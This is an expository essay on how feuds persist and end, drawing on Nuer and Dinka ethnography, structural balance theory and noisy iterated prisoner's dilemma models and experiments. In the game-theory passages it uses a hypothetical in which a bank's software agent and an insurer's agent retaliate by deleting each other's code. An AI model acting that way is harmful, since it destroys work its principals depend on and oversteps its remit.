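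Grueter and White found that intermarriage did not help to predict internal war, and they dropped it from their model. Internal war was more common where couples lived with the husband's kin. They had expected the opposite, but the result agreed with the Otterbeins' finding. The standardised coefficient was 0.18, so a typical difference in residence went with about a fifth of a typical difference in internal war. External war also went with more internal war, again contrary to what they had expected, and its coefficient was much larger, at 0.52. Trade went with slightly less internal war (−0.14), but that could be chance (p = 0.07). The effect of residence was stronger in societies that also fought outsiders, so Grueter and White suggested that the combination splits communities and turns them against each other.

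This is the largest test of intermarriage here, and it counts against any simple belief that marriage pacifies. But it has several weaknesses as a test of Gluckman's argument. The marriage rating ranges from places where nearly everyone marries within the community to places where nearly everyone marries outside it. It doesn't record whether the spouses come from the groups that people fight, or what either family would lose if the marriage failed. The study also measures how often communities fought, whereas Gluckman's claim was mostly about whether their fights ended in a settlement. Two peoples could start the same number of fights while one settled within a month and the other kept fighting for thirty years.

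Reverse causation is also a problem, because it could hide any calming effect of marriage ties. If families sometimes give a daughter in marriage to end a feud, as they did in Turkey, peoples who fight a lot will have more such marriages. The ratings are also uncertain. Grueter and White found that the people who coded the wars had disagreed about which ones were internal, because it was often unclear whether two communities belonged to the same society. Grueter and White called their own results tentative.

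The smaller studies they review disagree about whether marriage between groups reduces fighting. Kelly (2000) found relatively little war among foraging peoples where more than 60 percent of marriages were between local communities. Kang (1979) compared feuding in societies that married out and societies that married in, and found no support for the idea that marrying out brings peace. In New Guinea, Hayano saw no calming effect of intermarriage among the Tauna Awa, while Podolefsky suspected that a fall in marriages between tribes under colonial rule had led to more war in parts of the highlands. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men whose groups exchanged wives also joined each other in killing raids, so a marriage may provide allies for an attack as well as a reason to avoid one.

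Even the Nuer evidence is mixed on this point. Glickman argued in 1971 that the families who had most recently married into an area remained strangers to the established lineage and were tied to it by unpaid bridewealth. These debts served as insurance for the lineage, which could collect cattle when it lost its own to disease or theft. It used force if necessary, and the deepest hatreds arose between these groups. None of the comparisons of whole societies recorded who owed what to whom.

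### Nuer and Dinka across a colonial boundary

A history can show whether the ties or the peace came first, which a comparison of societies can't. In *Tribal Boundaries and Border Wars*, Johnson (1982) followed relations between the Nuer and their Dinka neighbours along the Sobat and Zaraf rivers from about 1860 to 1976. He used government archives and interviews with Nuer and Dinka, most of which he did in 1975 and 1976. Other writers had usually described the two peoples as constant enemies.

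In the nineteenth century the Nuer expanded eastward and took Dinka land by force. They then absorbed many individual Dinka, and kinship tied the two peoples so closely that some Nuer groups had more to do with nearby Dinka than with distant Nuer. These ties kept hostilities from spreading. The Nuer kept raiding but became more selective about which Dinka they attacked, and by the end of the century several religious leaders were deliberately building a mixed community.

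British-led officials then tried to separate the Nuer and Dinka into distinct political units, and tension rose between some of the neighbouring settlements. This is the nearest thing in the record to an experiment in weakening the ties between neighbours without moving them apart, and the rise in tension favours Gluckman. According to Johnson, the separation eventually failed because the ties were too strong. The policy was in force in the early 1930s, when Evans-Pritchard collected the data for his picture of Nuer and Dinka as natural opponents, so the opposition he described may have been partly a result of the policy.

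But the officials also did other things that could provoke raids. The governor of one province complained that officials in the neighbouring province had driven a man named Macar to raid by seizing his cattle. It is hard to know how much of the trouble came from such acts and how much from the separation. Some of the raids may not have been retaliation. A man who was an adult when the Lou Nuer raided the Bor Dinka in the 1910s told Johnson that the Lou were answering thefts of their cattle, but the son of one of the organisers said that they had simply wanted cattle. Kinship could restrain either kind of raid, but only retaliatory raids would be part of a feud.

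The order of events supports two of the explanations at different times. The fighting over land had to subside before Nuer and Dinka could become relatives, so peace first made the ties possible. Once the ties existed, they seem to have limited later raids. A study of the two peoples in a single year, such as 1900, would have found relatives who seldom fought each other, but could not have shown whether the ties or the peace came first.

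### When bloodwealth stopped ending feuds

Among the western Dinka, who live around Gogrial in South Sudan, families still recognised bloodwealth in 2012, but many no longer believed in it. As among the Nuer, the cattle were meant to pay for a wife married to the dead man's name. A religious leader called a master of the fishing spear then sacrificed an ox, and the two families divided the meat. If the payment could not provide a wife, the dead man was left without descendants and his relatives were still obliged to avenge him.

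Government weakened this arrangement in several steps. From the 1920s official chiefs' courts took over compensation, and in time they fixed standard rates that did not follow the price of a marriage. The courts did not insist on the sacrifice either. By the 1940s Dinka were complaining that the courts decided cases long before the families were ready to be reconciled. The western Dinka evidently wanted time for the anger to pass before they accepted anything, whereas Gluckman's account might suggest that any delay before retaliation is useful.

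After 2005, oil money reached South Sudan's new political elite, who bought enormous herds and drove up the cost of marrying. In 2013, compensation for a killing was thirty-one cattle, while an ordinary marriage cost between fifty and a hundred and a government leader might pay four hundred. Thirty-one cattle were too few to marry a wife for the dead man or to hurt a killer whose relatives owned thousands. Poorer relatives also had to contribute to compensation for killings they had no part in, including some that happened while rich men were enlarging their herds. One chief, whose daughter had been shot dead by a soldier at a student demonstration, received his cattle and said he would rather have had the soldier killed.

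This doesn't refute Gluckman, because in-laws and neighbours can press for a settlement only if there is one the injured family could accept, and here the customary settlement no longer served its purpose. It does show that a way of settling feuds can fail even while its name, court and official price remain. An observer who noted only that the western Dinka had bloodwealth would have expected their feuds to end more often than they did.

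Some chiefs found ways around the problem. In 2012 a state governor set up a special court to hear the unintentional killings among a series of clan killings. The rest were to go to the High Court, which favoured the death penalty. The chief in charge of the special court thought executions would only create more deaths to avenge, so he ruled that men who gave a warning before a cattle raid had not intended to kill, even if they had aimed at people and shot them. This let him keep the cases and order compensation.

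By 2014, the western Dinka and the Nuer had hardly any court to take their disputes to. A large peace meeting at Wunlit in 1999 had ended without either side paying compensation, partly because there were too many dead to pay for. In 2014, during the civil war, a group of young Nuer came across some Dinka men hunting near the front line and killed one of them. The dead man's mother came from a Nuer family. His parents had married when the two peoples were at peace, and his relatives did not want to lose the connection, so they crossed the front line to ask for cattle instead of taking revenge. The killer's family refused at first, saying that nobody owed anything in wartime. The local official on the Nuer side would not let his administration rule on the case, and the chiefs took this as permission to hear it out of his sight. They met well away from the tree where the court usually sat and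 ordered the killer's family to pay.

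## Structural balance, and why it predicts that divided loyalties will not last

Structural balance theory predicts that friendships like the one between the Dinka family and its Nuer in-laws are hard to keep in wartime. Anyone with two friends who are enemies of each other comes under pressure to reconcile them or drop one. Gluckman's argument relies on the same pressure, but he expected it to produce a settlement. In the theory, it can also produce two camps with no friendships between them, so we need to know what determines which outcome occurs.

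### Four kinds of triad

The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed in 1946 that people try to keep their likes and dislikes consistent. If Rosa likes Tom and they both dislike Tom's landlord, her attitudes are consistent. But if Tom likes the landlord and she doesn't, she feels a strain, which she can relieve by thinking better of the landlord or worse of Tom.

In 1956 Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary turned this idea about one person's attitudes into a definition for signed networks. A triad is balanced if the product of its three signs is plus and unbalanced if it is minus. There are four possibilities, because a triad can have zero, one, two or three minus signs.

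| Signs | Product | Balanced? | Who the parties are |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | + | Yes | Three friends |
| + + − | − | No | One party friendly with two enemies (a divided-loyalty triad) |
| + − − | + | Yes | Two friends with a common enemy |
| − − − | − | No | Three enemies |

They also proved a theorem about complete networks, in which every two parties are either friends or enemies. If every triad in such a network is balanced, then either everyone is friends with everyone else, or there are two camps, with only friendly ties inside each camp and only hostile ties between them.

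We can prove this by choosing any person, say Nora, and putting her and all her friends in one camp and all her enemies in the other. Any two of her friends must be friends with each other, because otherwise Nora would be friends with two people who are enemies. Any two of her enemies must also be friends, because otherwise they and Nora would be three mutual enemies. And each of her friends must be an enemy of each of her enemies, because otherwise that friend would be friends with both Nora and her enemy. If Nora has no enemies, there is only one camp.

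In 1967, the sociologist James Davis relaxed the definition of balance to allow triads of mutual enemies, so a balanced network can have any number of hostile camps. The only triads he still ruled out were those with a single hostile tie. These include the triad of Gluckman's peacemaker, who has friendly ties to two sides that are hostile to each other.

Few real networks are complete. Joinet and Olarte (2026), in *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory*, restate the theorem for networks with missing ties. Such a network is balanced if one can fill in the missing ties so that every triad is balanced. This is possible exactly when every closed loop of ties contains an even number of hostile ones. A marriage between feuding families fails the test. Suppose a husband and wife get on with each other, and each gets on with their own brother, but the two brothers are enemies.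 The loop through the couple and their brothers has four ties, one of them hostile. Whatever the husband feels about his wife's brother, at least one triad will be unbalanced.

### Where Gluckman and the theory disagree

*Analysis of a Continuous-time Model of Structural Balance* (Marvel, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2010) describes the pressures on a woman called Anna, who is friends with two men who dislike each other. Each man may urge her to drop the other, and she may try to bring them together. Gluckman wrote about people in Anna's position who try to make peace, and said much less about the friends who urge them to choose a side.

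A balanced triad can become unbalanced. Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, in *Social Balance on Networks*, give the example of somebody who is friends with a married couple. When the couple divorce and start criticizing each other, the friend may find it simplest to stay friends with only one of them. A killing has a similar effect on a larger scale. It makes two families enemies, so everybody with ties to both now has friends who are enemies of each other.

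Gluckman and structural balance theory agree that people with divided loyalties are in an uncomfortable position, but they disagree about how it ends and whether the ties survive. In Gluckman's account, the marriages survive the feud and can help settle the next one. If people often take sides instead, each feud breaks some of the friendships that might have ended a later one. The Tonga killing shows both processes, since couples were living apart before in-laws carried the offer of settlement.

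A village can therefore be perfectly balanced without being peaceful, as when it is split into two camps that hate each other. If two families are at feud but dozens of people have in-laws on the other side, the village is badly unbalanced, although by Gluckman's argument it has better prospects for peace.

### Two hostile pairs and a fifth party

Suppose A and B are friends, C and D are friends, and each pair is hostile to the other. E is friendly with all four. The five agents form ten triads. The four triads without E each contain two friends and a common enemy, so they are balanced. The triads E forms with A and B and with C and D are also balanced, because all three members are friends. In the remaining four, E is friendly with two agents who are hostile to each other, so those triads are unbalanced.

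E could take a side by dropping C and then D. Or the enemies could make up one pair at a time, with A befriending C and then D, and B doing the same. The table shows the number of unbalanced triads after each change.

| | Start | 1 change | 2 changes | 3 changes | 4 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E takes a side | 4 | 3 | 0 | – | – |
| The enemies make up | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Both routes end with every triad balanced, but the number of hostile ties rises from four to six if E takes a side and falls to zero if the enemies make up.

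Reconciling the two sides also raises the number of unbalanced triads before lowering it. When A befriends C, E no longer has to choose between them, but A now has a friend who is B's enemy, and C has a friend who is D's enemy. If everyone makes only changes that do not raise the number of unbalanced triads, E always ends up taking a side.

People can avoid this difficulty by reconciling as groups. When a Nuer family accepted bloodwealth, it settled on behalf of all its members. This amounts to changing all four hostile ties at once, so the count goes straight from four to zero. That is another reason, besides saving face, to think Gluckman's argument needs a recognised means of settlement.

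The outcome also depends on the number of peacemakers. If E is replaced by three people who are friends with one another and with A, B, C and D, there are twelve unbalanced triads. If one of the three drops C, two triads become balanced but three others become unbalanced, because that peacemaker and C are both still friends with D and the other two peacemakers. If A befriends C, three triads become balanced and two become unbalanced. So only enemies becoming friends reduces the number of unbalanced triads, and the process continues until everyone is friends. With two peacemakers, either first step leaves the number unchanged.

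In this very artificial case, two enemies who make up reduce the number of unbalanced triangles only if the peacemakers outnumber all the other members of both camps. Two camps of ten would need nineteen peacemakers, which is discouraging for large groups. But the calculation treats every tie as equally important and makes the peacemakers outsiders, whereas a Nuer husband belonged to one of the camps and could argue with it from inside.

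### When ties keep changing

*Dynamics of Social Balance on Networks* (Antal, Krapivsky and Redner, 2005) studies what happens when people in a large network resolve their unbalanced triads one after another. Its simplest model repeatedly picks a triad at random from a complete network. If one party is friends with two people who are enemies of each other, the enemies reconcile with probability *p*, and otherwise the party in the middle breaks with one of them. If all three are enemies, two of them become friends. Nobody considers how the change affects other triads.

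Resolving a divided-loyalty triad adds a friendly tie with probability *p* and removes one with probability 1 − *p*. When *p* is one half, these effects cancel on average, but resolving a triad of three enemies always adds a friendly tie, so the network drifts towards friendship. When *p* is one half or more, everybody in a large network almost certainly ends up friends. When *p* is below one half, friendships break faster than they form, and a finite network ends up split into two hostile camps.

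The two camps can take an extremely long time to form. Each tie in a network of *N* parties belongs to *N* − 2 triads, so changing it to balance one triad can unbalance many others. When *p* is below one half, the time to reach balance grows roughly as e to the power *N*², whereas above one half it grows only as the logarithm of *N*. Meanwhile the share of friendly ties in a large network stays close to

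ρ = 1 / (1 + √(3(1 − 2*p*)))

and the share of divided-loyalty triads close to 3ρ²(1 − ρ). At *p* = 1/3, when each tie in an unbalanced triad is equally likely to change, half of all ties are friendly and three-eighths of triads have divided loyalties. That share reaches its maximum of four-ninths when *p* is about 0.46, just below the point at which divided loyalties die out. In this model, then, no particular divided loyalty lasts, but new ones can keep appearing for as long as anyone is likely to watch.

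We can read Gluckman's six conditions as reasons to expect a high *p*. The Nuer had a price for a death and a chief to arrange its payment. The Turkish villagers had neither, so *p* was presumably lower there. But the model gives every triad the same *p*, so it can't represent a husband who values his brother far more than his brother-in-law.

Antal and colleagues also tried the rule applied above to the five parties, in which people consider their whole circle before changing a tie. Under this rule the network settles quickly, and the result depends on what share of ties were friendly at the start. If the share is below about 40 per cent, the network splits into two camps of nearly equal size. Higher starting shares produce more unequal camps, and above about two-thirds everybody ends up friends.

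Another model takes account of how strong the ties are. Krzysztof Kułakowski, Przemysław Gawroński and Piotr Gronek proposed the equation d*X*/d*t* = *X*², where *X* is a table of the ties between all the parties, with positive numbers for friendship and negative ones for hostility. For two parties *i* and *j*, it becomes

d*x*ᵢⱼ/d*t* = Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ*x*ₖⱼ

The tie between *i* and *j* changes at a rate equal to the sum, over every third party *k*, of *k*'s tie with *i* times *k*'s tie with *j*. If *k* likes both or dislikes both, this pushes *i* and *j* to become friendlier. If *k* likes one and dislikes the other, it pushes them to become more hostile.

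Suppose a man's friendship with his brother has strength 3 and his friendship with his wife's brother has strength 2. His brother and his wife's brother are enemies, with strength −1. In a three-party version of the equation, the man's friendships push the two enemies together at a rate of 3 × 2 = 6. Their enmity pushes him away from his wife's brother at a rate of 3 and from his own brother at a rate of 2. The enmity disappears before either friendship does, and all three become friends. If the enmity had started at −4, the man would have fallen out with his wife's brother instead.

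Marvel and colleagues prove that this version always leads to a balanced triad if the three starting values are different. Their proof also implies that the weakest tie changes sign, because the squares of the three strengths fall at the same rate. In this model, Gluckman is right whenever the feud is weaker than both of the peacemaker's friendships. The feud may rarely be that weak on the day after a killing, which is one reason it could help for the leopard-skin chief to wait some weeks before negotiating.

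For large networks with random starting ties, they prove that the equation almost always leads to balance. If the average tie is friendly at the start, all or nearly all the parties end up friends. If the average is zero, the network splits into two camps of roughly equal size. It also splits if the average is hostile, at least when the ties do not vary too much. They suggest that a divided community might therefore put its quarrel aside, build friendships across the divide, and only then return to the quarrel.

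The outcome can be predicted from the leading eigenvector of the starting table, which is the pattern of ties that the equation magnifies fastest. For the five parties above, if every tie starts with a strength of 1, this pattern is the split between the two pairs, and E joins whichever pair it likes slightly better. But if E's four friendships are more than √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as the other ties, the fastest-growing pattern is friendship among all five, and the enemies make up. So one peacemaker can be enough if everyone values its friendship highly.

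The equation is unrealistic, since tie strengths become infinite in a finite time. Marvel and colleagues reply that the camps have formed by then, and they call the model a "mathematical cartoon" of a single social force. Their version also gives each party a tie to itself, which only grows and so tends to reinforce that party's other ties. In their review of the field, *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), Vaccario, Górski and colleagues suspect that the result for large networks holds without these self-ties, but nobody has proved it.

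### How balanced real networks are

People report far more friends than enemies, which makes it hard to tell whether they are avoiding unbalanced triads. If 80 per cent of ties were friendly and these were placed at random, about 61 per cent of triads would still be balanced. Researchers therefore keep a real network's ties in place, randomly reshuffle which ones are friendly and which are hostile many times, and check which types of triad are more common in the real network than in the shuffled ones.

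In 2010, Jure Leskovec and colleagues compared how often each kind of triad occurs with how often it would occur by chance, using data from the review site Epinions, the technology site Slashdot and elections of Wikipedia administrators. On Epinions and Wikipedia, only the divided-loyalty triads were rarer than chance, as Davis's version of the theory predicts. The Slashdot results were less clear because they depend on how ties are counted. Vaccario and colleagues found that the Slashdot network has 1,508,105 triads if two people who rated each other are counted as having two ties, and 579,565 if they are counted as having one. This choice reverses the result for two of the four kinds of triad.

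Shuffling signs across the whole network also doesn't account for some people making more enemies than others. Two later studies, by Gallo and colleagues and by Hao and Kovács, corrected for this and found that triads of three enemies were rarer than expected by chance in social networks too. This supports Cartwright and Harary's stricter version.

This is good evidence that people avoid or resolve divided loyalties, but it doesn't count against Gluckman, because a divided-loyalty triad disappears whether the enemies make up or the person in the middle takes a side. To learn which happened, researchers would have to follow the same three people through a quarrel. Balance can increase as a group becomes more divided. Vaccario and colleagues reproduce a comparison of United States senators, based on which of them sponsored bills together, in which the Senate was both more balanced and more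 polarised in 2015–17 than in 1979–81.

Marvel and colleagues tested their equation on two splits whose outcome they already knew. One was in a karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had watched break in two. The equation put 33 of the 34 members in the right faction, but only after they either lowered every measured tie by 0.58 (the smallest reduction that gave this result) or made the tie between the two leaders strongly hostile. The other test used a 1939 measure of how well 17 countries got on, and correctly sorted all but Denmark and Portugal into the Allied and Axis sides. These tests show that the equation can find camps in data from a time when people were already dividing, but they provide little evidence about how often people in the middle make peace.

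The evidence for balance is weaker among states. Vaccario and colleagues report that studies covering long periods find no steady movement towards balance, although the network of states is closer to it than it would be if its signs were reshuffled. Support for the theory varies by period and by what researchers count as hostility, which can range from a brief military confrontation to a rivalry that lasts for decades. Most pairs of states have neither an alliance nor an open conflict, so most possible triads are incomplete.

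The alliances before the First World War are a favourite example. According to Antal and colleagues, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia formed the Three Emperors' League in 1872, which left France isolated. Russia's war with Turkey in 1877 and Austria-Hungary's tensions in the Balkans broke up the League. Germany kept an agreement with Russia for some years while allied with Austria-Hungary, but let it lapse in 1890. France allied with Russia in 1891–94 and reached an understanding with Britain in 1904, and Britain and Russia settled their differences in 1907. This left Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy in one camp and France, Russia and Britain in the other.

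Germany gave up one of two friends that were at odds with each other, while Britain and Russia, both friends of France, reconciled. These are the two ways the theory allows divided loyalties to end. The reconciliation between Britain and Russia also completed one of the alliances that went to war in 1914. Antal and colleagues admit that their history is very incomplete, and they chose a case that fits the theory. Still, the case shows that a peacemaker's success can make a larger conflict worse.

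*Inference for Balance in Dynamic Signed Networks* (Shang, Zhang and Tang, 2026) estimates how balanced a changing network is at a given date by averaging the product of signs over all possible triads, using information from nearby dates to reduce the error. It suggests that a low score among states may mean a less stable set of alliances and disputes, and a high score more coherent blocs. A rising score can also be a warning sign, as it would have been in 1907, when the European powers were dividing into the opposing blocs of the First World War.

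### Why divided loyalties may persist

A person can stay friendly with two enemies for years, most simply because nobody feels strongly enough to force a choice. Marvel and colleagues assume strong feelings, which are absent from much of ordinary life. Ties also change for reasons unrelated to balance, such as when people move house or do each other a favour. Physicists represent such changes as random noise and ask how much of it a balanced network can withstand.

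The pressure to resolve divided loyalties depends heavily on how many ties there are. In a complete network, each tie belongs to many triads, all of which influence it. According to Vaccario and colleagues, if only half of the possible ties exist, a network in which everyone starts as friends breaks up with a quarter as much noise as a complete one. If the parties form a flat triangular grid, in which each tie belongs to just two triads, any noise prevents lasting balance. The pressure should thus be strongest in a small village where everybody deals with everybody else. This fits the Nuer habit of settling quickly with neighbours, but the same pressure could also split a village into two camps.

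People can also keep different kinds of tie separate. The herdsman shared by feuding Turkish lineages presumably got on with both, and nobody seems to have asked him to choose. Some researchers count balance separately for each kind of tie, so two parties can trade with each other and be political enemies without making the network unbalanced. Patrick Doreian and Andrej Mrvar proposed a relaxed definition of balance that allows for mediating groups, which are on good terms with two groups hostile to each other. Vaccario and colleagues note that researchers have since found such structures in real networks.

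Mediators can even be stable under the ordinary definition, if there are enough of them. Antal and colleagues describe a network of nine people in three groups of three, in which one group is friendly with both of the others and those two are enemies. It contains 27 divided-loyalty triads, but changing any single tie would increase that number, so they call it a jammed state. A mediator who broke with one side would fall out with the other mediators' friends, and two enemies who made up would upset their own groups. In their simulations, networks with random starting ties rarely jammed. But *Social Balance on Networks* (2022), a later paper with the same main title, found that jammed states are far more numerous than previously shown and that a network can reach one from any start that is not too friendly. Some jammed states also re-form after a disturbance that changes a fixed share of everyone's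 ties.

Lineage K in Sakaltutan, which was friendly with both V and M, may have been in this position. Stirling did not report that either side made K's men choose, but K's men didn't bring about a peace either. The case contradicts balance theory if the theory predicts a quick resolution, and Gluckman if divided loyalties are supposed to be enough for a settlement. But V and M had largely stopped dealing with each other, so one could also treat the tie between them as missing rather than hostile. There would then be no triad to resolve until an incident, such as somebody insulting a woman or fetching a gun, made the tie hostile.

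## Why retaliation between two parties repeats

Two parties can retaliate against each other indefinitely because one of them made a mistake, even if both want peace and follow a sensible rule for responding to harm. This is how game theorists explain why two parties keep hurting each other long after the original offence, and the explanation requires neither hatred nor a third party. A signed network shows only that the two parties are enemies, not why they keep retaliating.

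### How one mistake echoes

The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. For the bank's agent and the insurer's agent, cooperating could mean leaving each other's code alone, and defecting could mean deleting some of it. If both cooperate, each scores 3 points, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, that player scores 5 and the other 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Two players who meet once and care only about their own scores will therefore both defect and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

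If two parties meet repeatedly, each can base its choice on what the other did earlier. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for programs that played this repeated game, and Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. An opponent who defects gains 2 points at first, but must then either score 0 once to restore cooperation or settle for 1 point a round. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reran the second tournament 25,000 times with the 63 original programs, and tit for tat won 63 per cent of the runs.

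Axelrod's programs, however, never made a move by mistake. The table shows what happens between two tit-for-tat players, A and B, if A defects once by mistake.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |
| B | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| A's score | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
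| B's score | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In round 3, B copies A's mistake while A copies B's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Nothing in the rule can end this retaliation cycle. Both players now average 2.5 points a round.

Further mistakes can end this alternating retaliation or make it worse. If the player due to defect cooperates by mistake, both cooperate again, but if the player due to cooperate defects by mistake, both defect and keep copying each other's defections. When every move has the same small chance of going wrong, the players in the long run spend a quarter of their time in each of four situations: both cooperate, both defect, only A defects, or only B defects. Each player's average payoff per round is then (3 + 1 + 5 + 0)/4, or 2.25.

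Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a formula that also covers unequal mistakes. Let *a* be the chance that a player defects after the other cooperated, and *b* the chance that a player cooperates after the other defected. With these payoffs, each player's long-run average is

(*a*² + 5*ab* + 3*b*²) / (*a* + *b*)²

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so when the two are equal, the average falls to 2.25 whether mistakes happen once in ten moves or once in a million. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, had already shown that even the slightest noise, as game theorists call such mistakes, makes tit for tat do much worse. But rare mistakes take a long time to lower the average. If one move in a thousand goes wrong, the first mistake comes after about 500 rounds on average, and a pair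 that plays only 200 rounds will usually finish without one.

### Forgiveness, contrition and restraint

Forgiving at random can stop the echo. A player using generous tit for tat always cooperates after the other player cooperates, and does so with probability *q* after the other defects. The retaliation ends the first time either player forgives. If *q* is one third, a mistake leads to two retaliations on average.

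The amount of forgiveness needs a limit, because a player who always forgave would be easy to exploit. The limit is the smaller of these two fractions:

(2*R* − *S* − *T*) / (*R* − *S*) and (*R* − *P*) / (*T* − *P*)

Here *R* is the score for cooperating together (3), *P* the score for defecting together (1), *T* the score for defecting alone (5) and *S* the score for cooperating alone (0). The fractions come to one third and one half, so *q* should be at most one third. The one-third limit is for an opponent who defects once and then cooperates again. The opponent gains 2 points by defecting and loses 3 if the other player retaliates in the next round, so defecting gains nothing on average as long as the chance of retaliation is at least two thirds. The one-half limit is for an opponent who always defects. This opponent averages 1 + 4*q* points a round, which exceeds the 3 points for cooperating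 only if *q* is above one half.

Molander concluded that a player can be generous without risking exploitation. This holds against an opponent who responds to incentives, because exploiting the generous player earns no more than cooperating. But an opponent who always defects still harms the generous player, who averages only 0.67 points while the defector averages 2.33. If the player used tit for tat instead, both would average 1.

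A computer experiment by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, which Núñez Rodríguez and Neves set out to explain, illustrates the danger. It started with 100 rules in equal numbers, and rules that scored well spread at the expense of the others. At first, rules that almost always defected nearly took over. Then a rule very close to tit for tat spread. Much later, a generous rule that forgave about a third of defections replaced it, but apparently only after the stricter rule had removed most of the defectors.

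Contrite tit for tat instead stops the echo by tracking who is at fault. A player who defects without provocation loses good standing. The other player may then defect once without losing standing, and the offender accepts this and cooperates. In the table, A would cooperate in round 4 because B's defection was deserved, ending the quarrel after one retaliation. E. Adamson Hoebel similarly distinguished punishment from feud by whether the killer's kin accepted the avengers' act as just. The Nuer also had ways of admitting fault, such as sending a wounded man's people the spear and a sheep.

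A contrite player loses nothing extra against a constant defector, because the defector never regains good standing. But contrition requires both players to agree about who is at fault. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) treats standing as public information and looks for a remedy that two players can use without it.

Players can also use tit for two tats, defecting only after two defections in a row, so that an isolated mistake provokes no retaliation. But an opponent can then defect every other round without ever being punished. The table compares these rules, assuming that both players use the same one when the mistake occurs. In the last two columns, the exploiter's average score comes first and the other player's second.

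| Rule | Retaliations after one mistake | Exploiter always defects | Exploiter defects every other round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | Endless | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Generous (*q* = 1/3) | 2 on average | 2.33 and 0.67 | 3 and 2.17 |
| Contrite | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
| Tit for two tats | None | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1.5 |

Since steady cooperation brings 3 points, tit for two tats is the only rule here that makes exploitation more profitable than cooperation.

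Another possibility is to cap the retaliation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a game in which the players take turns. A player using the Forgiver rule answers a defection with one defection and then cooperates again, whatever the opponent has done since. After a mistake between two such players, each retaliates once and then both cooperate again. If they moved simultaneously, their single retaliations would fall in alternate rounds and the retaliation would continue, so the cap's success depends on the timing of moves. The cap also lets a player who always defects exploit the Forgiver every second round.

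The best remedy depends on the other players. Wu and Axelrod (1995) report in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that generosity is very effective against players who have not adapted to mistakes, while contrition is better against those who have. When Knight and colleagues gave every move in Axelrod's tournament a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent of moves. Otto Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat. It is much like tit for tat, but it can break out of alternating defections and turns hostile towards opponents who seem random or defect heavily. The winner cooperated slightly less often than the average program, so the field apparently still contained enough exploitable or hostile opponents to make caution worthwhile.

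### When each side thinks the other started it

A mistaken belief can start the echo even if nobody makes a wrong move. Suppose A and B both use the contrite rule and both cooperate in round 2, but B wrongly believes that A defected. B defects in round 3 and considers this a fair punishment. A did nothing wrong, so A considers it an attack and defects in round 4. B thought the matter was closed, so B takes this as a new attack and defects in round 5. From round 3 onwards, they make the same moves as in the first table. Each is following the contrite rule perfectly, because each is sure of being in good standing.

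The same thing can happen when both sides agree on the facts but disagree about which event was the first offence. The bank's agent deleted a slow function. It could count that as ordinary maintenance and say the quarrel began when the insurer's agent deleted a week of the bank's changes. The insurer's agent could count the loss of the function as the first attack and its own deletion as the reply.

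People may take harmless acts for hostile ones more often than they overlook real attacks, which would make *a* larger than *b* in the formula. When *a* is nine times *b*, two tit-for-tat players average 1.29 points, not much more than if they had never cooperated.

Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012) argue in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* that people can come into conflict even when they all mean to do the right thing. One cause is that they have different ideas of how to meet a general obligation. For example, two neighbours may agree that each should pay a fair share for a new fence, but one thinks this means half and the other thinks it depends on who has the dog. If the neighbour with no dog pays a third, the other may take this as cheating and respond.

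### Retaliation in the laboratory

Experiments with people usually use a public-goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), groups of four played for ten rounds. Each person received 20 tokens a round and could put any number into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to the contributor. Members then saw what the others had contributed and could pay to destroy a tenth or more of another member's earnings. Anyone punished could then pay to do the same to their punishers.

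In the sessions where the groups changed every round, 36 people punished each other 136 times. The person punished retaliated in a quarter of these cases. More than half of those who retaliated punished exactly as hard, and about one in eight punished harder. By the final round people were contributing 3.1 tokens on average, compared with 1.8 when they could not punish. In a separate session, 12 people could punish without risk of retaliation, and they contributed 9.3 in the final round. This control group was small, but an earlier experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave a similar result.

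The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), attributes the breakdown in cooperation to people who contributed but were afraid to punish those who didn't. These groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. So the main damage came from people holding back from punishing, and retaliation was fairly limited. The design left little room for retaliation, because each round allowed only one response to a punishment and Nikiforakis changed the players' identifying numbers between rounds, so no one could carry on a grudge against a particular person.

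Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011), in *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, removed these limits. A round could last as long as people kept punishing, and in one version people kept the same identifying numbers, so a quarrel could carry over from one round to the next. Retaliation cycles, which they called feuds, were rare because people saw the danger and chose strategies that avoided it. But when quarrels could carry over, people became much less willing to punish, and contributions and earnings declined. In a 30-round follow-up, Engelmann and Nikiforakis found no evidence that punishment raised earnings, even with more time to do so.

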